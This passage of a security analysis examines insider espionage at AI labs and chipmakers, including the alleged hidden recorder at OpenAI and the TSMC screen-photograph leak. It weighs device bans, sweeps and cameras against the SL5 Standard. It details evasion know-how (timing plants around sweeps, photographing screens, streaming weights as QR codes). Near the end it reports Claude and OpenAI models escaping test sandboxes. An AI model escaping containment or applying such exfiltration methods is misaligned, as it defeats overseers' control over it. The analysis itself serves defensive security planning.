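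Prosecutors allege that Alfozan installed the recorder on about 28 September. The room had no security camera then. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near the room, which he had no authority to use, half a dozen times that month, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an early Associated Press report on the criminal complaint. A fuller version, The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, gives the number as nearly a dozen.

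After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room. The FBI says it filmed Alfozan entering and looking behind the television on 5 October. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes footage from that day as showing him planting the device, but OpenAI had found it five days earlier. The published evidence includes no film of anyone planting it.

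Security staff found a second, similar recorder on 5 October in a bag that Alfozan had left in a printer room. The bag also held his wallet and identification. TechSpot reports that he later collected the bag from lost property and said that a credit card, about $500 and two AirPods were missing. He allegedly did not mention the recorder, which security staff had removed.

The complaint also describes Alfozan's questions to two AI tools. According to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, between 17 August and 16 September he asked a workplace tool where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings were being held in a particular room that day. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times, identifies the tool as OpenAI's Codex. Prosecutors say he also used his wife's chatbot account to learn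 how to build the recorder. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* lists questions about recording continuously, starting when someone speaks, encrypting the card and listening live through a browser.

The indictment of 27 October kept the charge to interception and did not add theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). On 23 November prosecutors told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September, and many of these may have concerned trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Some had AI-generated transcripts, and he appeared to have uploaded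 at least some recordings to Dropbox, an online storage service.

Prosecutors stress that Alfozan was in frequent contact with Saudi officials and a member of the royal family. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to its government. According to Antena 3, they describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. That defense seems to dispute his motive more than his actions, but because he pleaded not guilty, the government still has to prove both.

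Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk, then ordered his release on 24 November on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week earlier, prosecutors had said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, which is a narrower claim than saying he stole it. The next day, the government asked for him to be returned to custody, and KQED reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. The trial is set for 20 January, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

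### Why conversations are worth recording

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover conversations, which a recorder in a meeting room would capture.

Transcribed speech takes up very little space. At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk comes to about 9,000 words, or 54 kilobytes of plain text. Antena 3 reports that prosecutors found more than 160 hours of recordings. Even if people had talked nonstop, transcripts of 160 hours would take up less than 9 megabytes, and a one-terabyte model is over 100,000 times as large. The limits on outgoing data that protect model weights would not detect a leak that small.

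Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights. They took most of the list from RAND's earlier work on model weights and added six, including surveillance inside the building, reading over someone's shoulder, and drawing secrets out of employees in conversation. Listening to a meeting may be enough to steal a research idea, but it is at most one step toward stealing weights, for example by revealing who holds a password.

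Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which use the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. They do not match particular protections to particular kinds of insight, because the same idea may exist in code, in documents and in people's memories.

| Level | What the company adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Basic security and good industry practice; from ISL2, limits on who knows what | Small |
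| ISL3 | Formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers | Noticeable |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated buildings divided into compartments and shielded against emissions, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to change how the whole company operates |

The main principle for protecting conversations is compartmentalisation, which means each person learns only what their work requires. This limits who attends a meeting and what they discuss, which reduces what any one employee can give away. A hidden recorder gets around this by capturing every conversation in the room, including those between people in different compartments. An executive conference room is especially exposed because executives are among the few people who discuss everything.

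Insiders are among the attackers ISL3 is meant to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Such a company could protect its servers very well and still have little defense against an insider with a $14 recorder.

The OpenAI recordings may not contain any algorithmic insights. According to CBS News, prosecutors say executives used the room to discuss proprietary research, but also strategy, commercial relationships and dealings with governments. A photograph on Alfozan's phone allegedly showed confidential terms for a partnership with another company. Information about strategy or partnerships could be valuable to a rival or a foreign state without helping anyone train a model. Until prosecutors describe the recordings in more detail, the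 case is better evidence that meetings are vulnerable to recording than that anyone has stolen a research method.

### Would the ban have stopped the recorder?

The SL5 Standard's device ban would apply only if OpenAI had made the conference room a Red Zone. That seems unlikely. CBS News reports that executives met government officials there around the time someone installed the recorder, and everyone without the highest clearance needs an escort in a Red Zone. A company following the standard would probably hold such meetings outside Red Zones, where the ban doesn't apply, even though executives may discuss the same secrets there.

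If the room had been a Red Zone, the ban would have removed any conference camera and microphones. The television could have stayed, because a screen connected by cable is not a remote-meeting device and the company could have taken out its Wi-Fi. The recorder would therefore still have had a hiding place and a powered USB port. CBS News says prosecutors allege that Alfozan had modified the recorder to prevent any data from passing to the television, so the port may have supplied only electricity. RAND's advice for SL4 is to remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy, which would have cut off this supply if the company had applied it to the television.

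Taking out the television would have made the recorder harder to use, but the device could still have run on a battery under the table. Someone would have had to return to change the battery, risking getting caught each time. The clearest footage in the case allegedly shows a return visit.

Phone lockers would have made almost no difference, since a spy would keep a thumb-sized board in a pocket. A phone ban stops employees from recording meetings they attend, but a planted recorder is useful for meetings its owner can't attend.

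A radio detector could have found the recorder only while it was transmitting. Even then, its signal would have been hard to notice among those from an ordinary office's phones and laptops, unless a ban had already removed those devices. The chatbot questions about live listening suggest that someone at least considered using Wi-Fi, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the recorder ever transmitted anything.

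The SL5 Standard's entry rules would have been a bigger obstacle than its device rules. The National describes Alfozan as a member of the product team, and he may not have qualified for the clearance needed to enter a Red Zone alone. The published accounts don't show whether the conference room was locked in September. His alleged entry on 5 October doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI was watching the room by then and may have deliberately left it open.

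None of these rules address the alleged questions about rooms and calendars. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access may show employees information they aren't cleared to see. Reports on the complaint describe Alfozan's alleged questions but not the tool's answers. A company could easily reduce this risk by hiding executives' meetings from the tool, though staff would find it slightly harder to arrange meetings with them.

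### Searches and sweeps

Infostart's *Nemzetbiztonsági ügy az OpenAI-nál* (2026), which relays the Washington Post, says the recorder was found during a security inspection. Antena 3 calls it a routine check. Neither says how often OpenAI inspects its rooms or whether the inspectors used any equipment. Checking behind the television would have been enough for someone who knew what should be plugged into it.

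The inspection came about two days after the alleged installation, but prosecutors describe recordings from throughout September, and Antena 3 puts them within three weeks of that month. If the dates are right, most of the recordings must come from an earlier use of the recorder or from another device, and nobody noticed it at the time. CBS News reports that Alfozan's phone held photographs of at least one other hidden recorder and of electronic equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms.

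The interval between sweeps largely determines how much a recorder can collect. If someone plants one at a random time, a monthly sweep, as RAND suggests for SL3, will find it after about 15 days on average. A weekly inspection, as at SL5, will find it after three and a half days on average. An employee who knows the schedule can plant the recorder just after one sweep and remove it just before the next, recording for almost the whole interval without a sweep finding it. Irregular sweeps are therefore more effective than the same number on fixed dates.

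Searches at the door could have found the recorder earlier, but only if the office had banned all personal electronics, as Red Zones do. Engineers in an ordinary office have innocent reasons to carry circuit boards, so a guard would have to guess what a board was for. Searching people on the way out is less promising, because a memory card is smaller than a fingernail and easy to hide. The bag search that turned up the second recorder differed from a routine check because OpenAI had already found the first one and was looking for whoever had planted it.

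It remains unclear how many rooms were recorded, whether anyone else received the files, and what was on the encrypted card behind the television. A prosecutor counted 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices but said only that dozens captured meetings at OpenAI, so many of the 160 hours may have nothing to do with the company.

### The missing camera

A camera in the conference room in September might have shown who planted the recorder. Instead, investigators had corridor footage of a man near a door, which is weak evidence because he worked in that office. The camera OpenAI added later produced much stronger evidence within days.

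The SL5 Standard, read literally, would forbid that camera in a Red Zone. A company that follows the rule protects its screens and whiteboards from a hacked camera but makes it harder to identify an employee who plants a bug.

A camera outside the room, aimed at the door, avoids most of this conflict. It can record everyone who enters without filming whiteboards or screens, if the door opens away from them. It can't show what people do inside, so its value depends on how recently the room was swept for devices. If 20 people enter each working day, investigators may have 400 entries to examine when the last clean sweep was a month ago, but only 20 when it was yesterday. In either case, someone who entered while the room was empty, with no meeting in the calendar, would stand out. The SL5 Standard's identity checks at the entrance already provide a similar record for a whole Red Zone, though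 not for each room inside it.

Two-person integrity puts a witness in the room, so an employee would need an accomplice or a distracted colleague to plant a recorder unseen. A colleague could easily miss this, because people often reach behind a television to fix a cable before a meeting. The rule is also hard to enforce in meeting rooms, where someone is always the first to arrive and the last to leave. A lock that opens only for two badges would help with arrivals, but one person could still stay behind.

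Neither measure would have replaced the camera OpenAI used after the discovery to see who came back for the recorder. The SL5 Standard could allow such a camera through a narrow exception. Once a sweep finds a bug, the security officer could move all sensitive meetings elsewhere and install a temporary camera with no microphone or network connection. If the camera were then hacked or stolen, it would reveal no secrets. The company would need to keep fake meetings on the room's calendar, because a suspect checking the bookings would notice if they all disappeared.

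## Phone bans in chip factories and the TSMC leak

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and many other companies. Its advantage over rivals lies largely in its manufacturing knowledge, so it restricts phones at its factories. Even so, between 2023 and 2025 a former employee collected photographs of secret documents about TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. According to the court that convicted him, he photographed colleagues' laptops in a meeting room for outsiders and in an engineer's home.

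### Phones at the factory gate

TSMC's *承攬商環安衛藍皮書* (2020), a handbook for contractors, has a chapter on protecting proprietary information that covers common violations and how TSMC grades them. The handbook also lists items that contractors may not take into a cleanroom, the filtered hall that houses the chipmaking machines. Cleanrooms generally exclude anything that sheds dust, so some of those items may be barred to keep the air clean rather than to protect secrets.

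小丰子3C俱樂部, a Taiwanese consumer-electronics website, gives more detail, but it relies on readers' accounts and may be wrong on some points. It describes a TSMC ban on any device that can connect to a network or store data. Employees, contractors and visitors hand in their phones at the site entrance, where TSMC keeps them in a storage area nicknamed the "phone farm". Equipment on the site blocks every mobile network except Chunghwa Telecom's.

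People inside TSMC's factories carry phones customised for the company, so their colleagues can still reach them. These were once basic handsets, but some staff may now use smartphones that run Facebook and the messaging app Line. This is more lenient than the SL5 Standard, which would allow no phone with a working radio, camera or microphone.

The safety of a company smartphone depends on the software that controls it. In March 2026 TSMC advertised for a manager to build its own control system for Android phones, with commands that take effect in real time (TSMC, 2026). Such systems can usually switch off a phone's camera, though the advertisement doesn't mention cameras or factories. If TSMC relies on such a setting, it accepts the same kind of protection that the NSA accepted for hearing aids.

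### The photographs

Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before joining the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which supplies TSMC with machines. Prosecutors said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines, which carve patterns into silicon, and win more orders, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

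Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft* draws on the court's summary of the facts to describe how Chen photographed the files. In August 2023 Chen met Wu Ping-chun, a former colleague, in an external meeting room at TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu. Wu opened a file about the 2-nanometre process on his work laptop and let Chen photograph it with his phone. In May 2025 another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, opened a secret file on a laptop at home over a remote connection, and Chen photographed that too.

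Chen Wei-chieh, who also worked at TSMC, sent pictures instead of arranging meetings. From May 2024, he used an unsuspecting colleague's password to get into the company's database. He may have taken the pictures with a phone inside a restricted building, but where he took them is unclear.

His pictures concerned the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2 nanometres. Several news reports call it 14-nanometre technology, which is far older. The confusion probably comes from Taiwan's list of protected technologies, which has a single entry for all processes of 14 nanometres and below.

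Prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko in August 2025, soon after the case became public. They later added Chen Wei-chieh, Tokyo Electron's subsidiary and one of its employees. The court gave its verdicts on 27 April 2026. The subsidiary told Reuters in May that it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reports where the other defendants' cases stood on 30 July, when the Supreme Court rejected two appeals.

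| Defendant | Role | Sentence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer, then at Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 years | Rejected; final |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC employee | 6 years | Rejected; final |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years | None; final |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years | None; final |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee | 10 months, suspended, and a fine of NT$1 million for destroying evidence | Pending in July 2026 |
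| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | TSMC supplier | Fine of NT$150 million (about $5 million), suspended if it pays the same sum to TSMC and the treasury | None |

Prosecutors charged the subsidiary with failing to supervise Chen Li-ming. They had no positive evidence that it took part in the theft, according to the law scholar Chang Chung-hsin in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (2026). Investigators did find TSMC secrets in the subsidiary's cloud storage. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties.

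### How TSMC noticed

TSMC said it found "unauthorized activities" during routine checks, according to TrendForce (2025). The company took the case to prosecutors on 8 July 2025 and has not publicly explained how it caught the engineers.

Chang, drawing on press reports, writes that TSMC records who opens a document, when, from where, on which device and for how long. Software looks for odd patterns, such as an outside login to the account of someone who is in the building, or a reader who turns every page at regular intervals. The page-turning check can catch someone photographing a long document, because that person tends to go through it at a steady pace.

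TrendForce relayed a newspaper's account of logins from home that each lasted exactly three minutes. Chang cites reports that the logins were kept that short to avoid an alarm, and that Chen Li-ming photographed a screen in a Starbucks near Hsinchu's science park. Domino Theory's account of the court's findings mentions neither the three-minute logins nor the café, so neither is a safe basis for designing an alarm.

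The monitoring was slow, whatever triggered it. Almost two years passed between the meeting at headquarters and TSMC's report to prosecutors. The monitoring also seems to have missed Chen Wei-chieh, whom prosecutors found, with help from Chen Li-ming, while examining Tokyo Electron's cloud storage. When someone uses a borrowed password, the log records the account's owner instead, and if the owner often reads similar files, the activity may not look unusual. Requiring a physical key or fingerprint at each login would make it harder to use someone else's account.

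The logs were more useful once investigators had suspects. After learning of the investigation, Chen Wei-chieh replaced his phone and work laptop, and Chen Li-ming deleted chat messages, according to the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *刑事裁定 114年度刑國營訴字第1號* (2026), which kept both men in custody. But they could not delete TSMC's own records, which the court lists among the evidence against Chen Wei-chieh.

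In a separate case, a former TSMC employee is accused of photographing his computer screen with his phone to copy secrets about an older process for power chips. TSMC had a video record of the remote session and used it to show which page of a presentation he had open at 7:46 one evening in December 2024, according to the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *刑事裁定 115年度刑營聲字第5號* (2026). Recording sessions may deter some employees, but it doesn't prevent them from photographing the screen.

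### What a camera gets past

Companies usually protect documents by controlling files, for example by blocking USB drives, scanning email attachments and limiting downloads. None of this stops someone from photographing a screen, because no file moves. Even perfect permissions would not prevent this, since anyone allowed to read a document can photograph it.

A person can take only a small amount of information this way, but it can be useful. Press reports cited by Chang put the number of photographs at more than 400. If each photograph shows 50 lines of code, 400 of them capture 20,000 lines. Taking one every ten seconds would require a little over an hour, and software can then convert the photographs to text. A training recipe, a table of experimental results or a design document would need far fewer photographs.

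Model weights would take far longer to photograph. A screen with 50 lines of 80 characters can show about 2,000 bytes of a weight file in hexadecimal, which uses two characters per byte. Photographing a one-terabyte model would take 500 million pictures, or about 158 years at the same pace.

Malicious software could speed this up by displaying the file as a stream of patterns for a phone to film. The largest standard QR code holds just under 3 kilobytes. At ten codes a second, a terabyte would take about 13 months, or less if the screen showed several codes at once. But as with the video-cable attack, few computers have both a screen and access to the weights.

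### The laptop that left the building

A phone ban protects information only while the information stays in the rooms where the ban applies. Wu's laptop made the secret accessible in a room meant for outsiders, and Ko's remote connection made it accessible in a private home. Searching everyone for phones at the factory gate would not have prevented either photograph.

TSMC told the court in the power-chip case that it strictly controls remote connections. Such controls can keep strangers out and stop an employee from saving a file, but a company can't search an employee's home for phones. It could monitor the employee by webcam, but that would be intrusive and would put a camera near secret documents. The only dependable rule for material that a single photograph would compromise is to forbid opening it at home.

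The SL5 Standard allows access only from inside Red Zones, so neither the visitors' room nor Ko's home could have had a connection to the file. To photograph it, Wu or Ko would have had to smuggle a phone into a Red Zone, and the device ban would then have been an obstacle. Two-person integrity would have helped less, because on both occasions the two people present were part of the scheme.

The court used a similar arrangement for its own files in the power-chip case. It let the defendant and his lawyer read TSMC's secrets as often and for as long as they liked, but only in a space and on equipment the court provided. They could not copy anything, take photographs or make notes. The judges reasoned that further copies would increase the risk of another leak.

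The ban on notes matters because a phone ban does not stop someone from taking secrets out on paper or on a laptop. TSMC has sued a former senior vice-president who joined Intel after retiring in July 2025, and prosecutors have been investigating whether he leaked secrets. Press reports cited by Chang allege that he left with dozens of boxes of notes. TSMC says he had asked research departments outside his authority to hold meetings and provide material. If the allegations are true, his rank gave him more access to secrets than a camera would have.

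### From factory staff to AI researchers

TSMC is good evidence that a company can develop technology quickly despite a phone ban. It began 2-nanometre production in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). But at least some of its engineers could open secret files from home during those years, so its record doesn't show that a company could work as fast if it confined everything to restricted rooms, which is what the SL5 Standard calls for at AI companies.

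Confinement is easier in a factory, because the people who run the machines have to be there anyway. TSMC's first large-scale remote-work policy, introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic, covered only employees away from the production lines, according to Wang's *TSMC initiates remote working*. Nearly all AI researchers would belong to that group. Their experiments often run on computers in another state, so coming to the office gives them no better access to the machines, and many are used to checking an experiment from home at night.

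An AI company would also have more trouble copying TSMC's monitoring. Researchers increasingly use AI agents that open many files quickly, often under an employee's account. An alarm for rapid or unusually regular reading would go off constantly unless the company gave each agent its own account and logged its activity separately from the employee's. Logs of what appears on an employee's screen would then be more informative than logs of the files the account opened.

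Stolen AI secrets may also have more potential buyers than stolen chipmaking secrets. Etching settings for one process may be of little use to someone without the right machines, and Chen Li-ming wanted them for a supplier that already made such machines. An algorithmic insight can be useful to any competitor with enough chips and skilled staff.

To protect its research, an AI company should first decide which code, results and documents nobody may open at home or in a visitors' room. If it starts with phone lockers and leaves remote access as it is, an employee can still photograph secret material on a screen at home.

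## What frontier AI companies disclose about their own rooms

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is publicly known to bar phones from the rooms where its researchers work. Anthropic publishes a lot about its security, but almost all of it concerns networks and accounts. Most public information about OpenAI's offices comes from press reports and job advertisements.

A company might keep its device rules secret to avoid helping attackers, so its silence doesn't prove that it has none. But a phone ban is hard to keep secret, because every visitor has to hand over their phone at the door. A company has a better reason to hide the dates of its sweeps for hidden devices than to hide a phone ban.

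### Anthropic's controls on networks and accounts

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. In a May 2025 report on them, Anthropic named six kinds of attack. One was physical attack, which included breaking into an office to steal devices or place "surveillance implants". Anthropic was therefore considering hidden microphones more than a year before OpenAI found one. Anthropic described its physical defences only briefly, listing layered office security, monitoring, guest management and secure destruction of storage media. It did not mention what guests or employees may carry.

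Disclosures about digital controls are much more specific. Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work lists ten notable controls that protect weights, none of which is a rule about rooms. They include requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights and requiring a new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts.

Only approved computers managed by Anthropic can log in to systems containing weights, which is the closest thing to a device rule. This keeps an employee's own phone from connecting to those systems, but the phone can still photograph a screen. Employees' computers can also run only approved software, which would make it harder to install the malware that covert channels need. Anthropic said in 2025 that this control and its monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware", so a capable state might still get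 past them.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, which is the same idea as the SL5 Standard's bandwidth cap. In 2025 it said its limits were preliminary and that it expected to lower them until a thief would struggle to copy a model unnoticed. It also said it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks.

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 standard to stop "basic" insiders, meaning employees with no access to systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it temporarily, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and is outside the standard's scope, even if they have no particular skill at spying. A device ban around the weights would mainly restrict these sophisticated insiders.

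Anthropic has at least planned to search for hidden devices. Anthropic (2023) keeps a public page on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the set of commitments that includes ASL-3. An October 2024 entry describes plans for regular sweeps "using advanced detection equipment", extra sweeps in response to particular threats, searches for intruders and tests of physical security. Anthropic called the plans non-binding. It said that many of the security measures in the entry were already in place, but didn't say which. Neither its 2025 summary of physical security nor its 2026 list of controls mentions sweeps, so outsiders can't tell whether they happen.

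### A secure laboratory without the physical part

In February 2026 Anthropic proposed an experiment that could have tested something close to a Red Zone office. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its security and safety targets, describes a "Mock Secure Research Environment", a very small copy of the company's main workflows under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical controls. Anthropic wanted to find out how much these conditions would reduce productivity.

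In May it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that the people involved could work on security across the company. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years.

By October, Anthropic had built a prototype isolated network and was running workloads in it to measure the effect on productivity. But Anthropic said in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work". The experiment therefore can't show how giving up phones and video calls would affect researchers, because they could test an isolated network with a phone on the desk.

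Anthropic now seems more confident about isolation for at least part of its work. It plans to run some trained models in isolated environments soon. This is probably easier than isolating research, because running a finished model requires less experimentation. Anthropic has also begun using controls that the project identified.

In the same update, Anthropic added a goal for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. The goal is one of a group of security improvements, and Anthropic aims to achieve a "strong majority" of them by 1 July 2027. Cloud providers presumably decide who may carry a phone into the machine rooms they run, but Anthropic will have to decide this for its own data centres.

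Anthropic thinks AI systems might be able to automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that forecast is right, the company could reach that point without having tested the physical controls.

The public roadmap has redactions, partly to avoid telling attackers about current protections, so it may leave out some physical measures. The redactions may hinder an outside attacker, but all full-time employees receive the full version, so a dishonest one could read everything in it.

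### OpenAI's fingerprint readers and offline computers

OpenAI tightened access to its offices and research in 2025, according to a Financial Times report that July. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* attributes the details to "several people close to" the company. Several other outlets repeated the details, but their accounts are not independent confirmation.

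In *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, McKay describes OpenAI's use of fingerprint scanners and its practice of keeping proprietary technology on isolated, offline computers. According to Dataconomy (2025), the scanners controlled entry to specific office areas, and any connection to an outside network needed explicit approval. OpenAI had also strengthened physical security at its data centres.

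OpenAI also restricted conversations, under a system called "tenting". SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that only employees admitted to a project could get information about it, and that the system covered the development of OpenAI's o1 model. McKay adds that the rules limited who could discuss sensitive projects in shared spaces. This protects research ideas from being overheard in a canteen or corridor. But it probably moves the most sensitive conversations into closed meeting rooms, which makes a hidden microphone there more valuable, and the recorder found in 2026 was in a conference room.

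OpenAI's offline computers resemble part of an SL5 Network, but it is unclear how many researchers use them or whether the company keeps phones away from them.

OpenAI reportedly sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Locks and offline computers would not prevent distillation, because it requires only customer access. They make more sense as protection against employees and spies.

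OpenAI advertised for a senior manager to build a programme of technical surveillance countermeasures, which includes searching for hidden microphones and cameras. The team's work extends to company events, travel and the homes of high-profile employees. This suggests a focus on protecting senior people. The advertisement does not show that anyone sweeps the rooms where researchers work.

OpenAI advertised for an engineer to design access control, video surveillance and intrusion detection for its data centres. OpenAI says another role in San Francisco involves regular security audits. To follow the SL5 Standard's camera ban strictly, a company would have to change this common security design or ask for an exception.

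OpenAI has also sought a personnel security specialist with Top Secret eligibility and current access to the kind of intelligence kept in SCIFs. Some of its staff therefore probably know the government's device rules well, but that doesn't mean OpenAI applies them to its own research.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted rooms | Layered office security and guest management; no details of particular rooms | Fingerprint readers for some office areas, according to press reports |
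| Phones and recorders in rooms | No public rule known | No public rule known |
| Sweeps for hidden devices | Regular sweeps planned in 2024 | Advertised for a manager to build a programme; found a recorder in 2026 |
| Offline systems | Prototype built; plans to run some models in isolation | Some technology on offline computers, according to press reports |
| Outgoing data | Speed limits around weights; outbound traffic from computing clusters blocked by default | Outside connections need explicit approval, according to press reports |
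| Data-centre buildings | New goal, with a target date of July 2027 | Recruiting for access control, cameras and audits |

### How secure the companies are

In *Security*, the May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few very advanced ones might have begun some SL4 work, while others seemed to be at a much lower level. Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate, because companies don't publish their levels. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart often deals with these companies but has a reason to emphasise how far they have to go. The estimate is 18 months old, and Anthropic at least has done a lot of security work since.

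RAND recommends phone bans only from SL4, so if the estimate was roughly right, the lack of known bans at these companies is unsurprising. RAND recommends sweeps from SL3, so for a company that says it has reached that level, the lack of public information about sweeps is a more important gap.

Anthropic's more recent assessment suggests that SL5 is still far off. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a document from the company, says Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers with new chains of software flaws from the threats its defences are meant to stop. Anthropic also said that no frontier developer could currently stop such attackers. It is well placed to judge its own defences but can know much less about its competitors'.

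The August report again lists ten controls on the weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so some of the controls may be weaker than their descriptions suggest. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes off easier ways to copy a model, such as distillation. A thief who can no longer copy a model by training on its answers has more reason to bribe someone with access to the weights. If Anthropic is right, physical security will become more important even if the weights are no more valuable.

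### Standards and incentives

Security certificates don't show whether a company controls devices in its rooms. In 2025 Anthropic held several, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used information security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation examined these and several other standards and found that they were not designed for training AI. For example, they don't define model weights as critical data, and they have no common vocabulary for weight theft. Companies therefore have to treat an AI site like an ordinary data centre or add controls of their own.

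The foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding what AI requires. This is sensible for networks, but a company that followed the advice would still have to decide on its own to add a phone ban and protection against radio emissions.

Anthropic's policy is also flexible. Under version 2.2, which was in force when Anthropic introduced ASL-3, the company had to show that its weights were "highly protected" against most attackers. Anthropic expected physical security to play a part in this, but the policy did not require any particular rule for rooms. Setting a goal in this way lets a company replace a weak measure with a better one, but it also means an outsider can't check compliance by watching whether people leave their phones in lockers.

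The SL5 Standard would allow such a check, but it is voluntary. Thiergart suggested that policymakers reward companies for reaching SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. These rewards might attract companies that are short of electricity and want to build quickly. A government that offered them would have to decide who inspects the rooms. Otherwise, a company could collect the benefit for a phone ban it doesn't enforce.

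### Intrusions through networks and vendors

Anthropic's recent incidents lend some support to its emphasis on networks. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a vendor's platform and obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models without permission. One was Mythos Preview, then among its most capable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and shut it off within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data. A phone ban in Anthropic's offices would not have prevented this, since the contractors worked elsewhere and used an ordinary online connection.

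An online attacker can try many companies from abroad with little risk of arrest, while someone who plants a recorder has to enter the building. A company with limited staff can therefore reasonably deal with online attacks first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and pausing most new product features. The effort began in April and included reducing the number of accounts with standing access to weights and making computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks in November to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress on safety and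 security was unsatisfactory by January.

This is a good argument against diverting engineers to build an SL5 office now, but a weak one against cheaper measures. A company can install phone lockers and hire people to sweep meeting rooms for hidden devices without taking anyone off network security.

Network incidents are also more likely to become known, regardless of how dangerous they are, because computers keep logs that investigators can search months later. A conversation recorded on a phone may leave no trace at the company. Thiergart's example of a theft was an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Google might never have found out if the engineer had photographed a whiteboard instead.

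Even with logs, a company can be wrong about which of its systems are isolated. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them online. Anthropic found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 test records, but the scan missed a set of tests that had also been online. The company found a fourth incident among those tests in August, then widened its search to about 481 million records.

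In a different failure, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a test environment that really was sealed. Both cases support physically removing radios from computers on an isolated network, as the stricter reading of the SL5 Standard requires, because neither a configuration mistake nor a software flaw can turn on a Wi-Fi card that has been removed. The comparison is limited because the tests involved network connections, not radios, and a test environment usually needs at least one connection to reach the model.

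Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners to check that an environment is sealed before every security test, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. A company could check its rooms in a similar way. Before a workstation joins an isolated network, someone could put a wireless hotspot next to it and see whether the workstation can connect.

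Anthropic's reliance on working from home would be a bigger obstacle to a device ban than its network priorities. In August 2026 it told staff in San Francisco to work from home for two days because its contract guards might strike, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. It normally required them to be in the office only about a quarter of the time. Under the SL5 Standard, nobody could do protected work at home, so a guard strike might stop research altogether. If Anthropic banned phones in its offices but let researchers open the same material at home, the ban might cover as little as a quarter of their working time.

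## Designs that keep most people away from the weights

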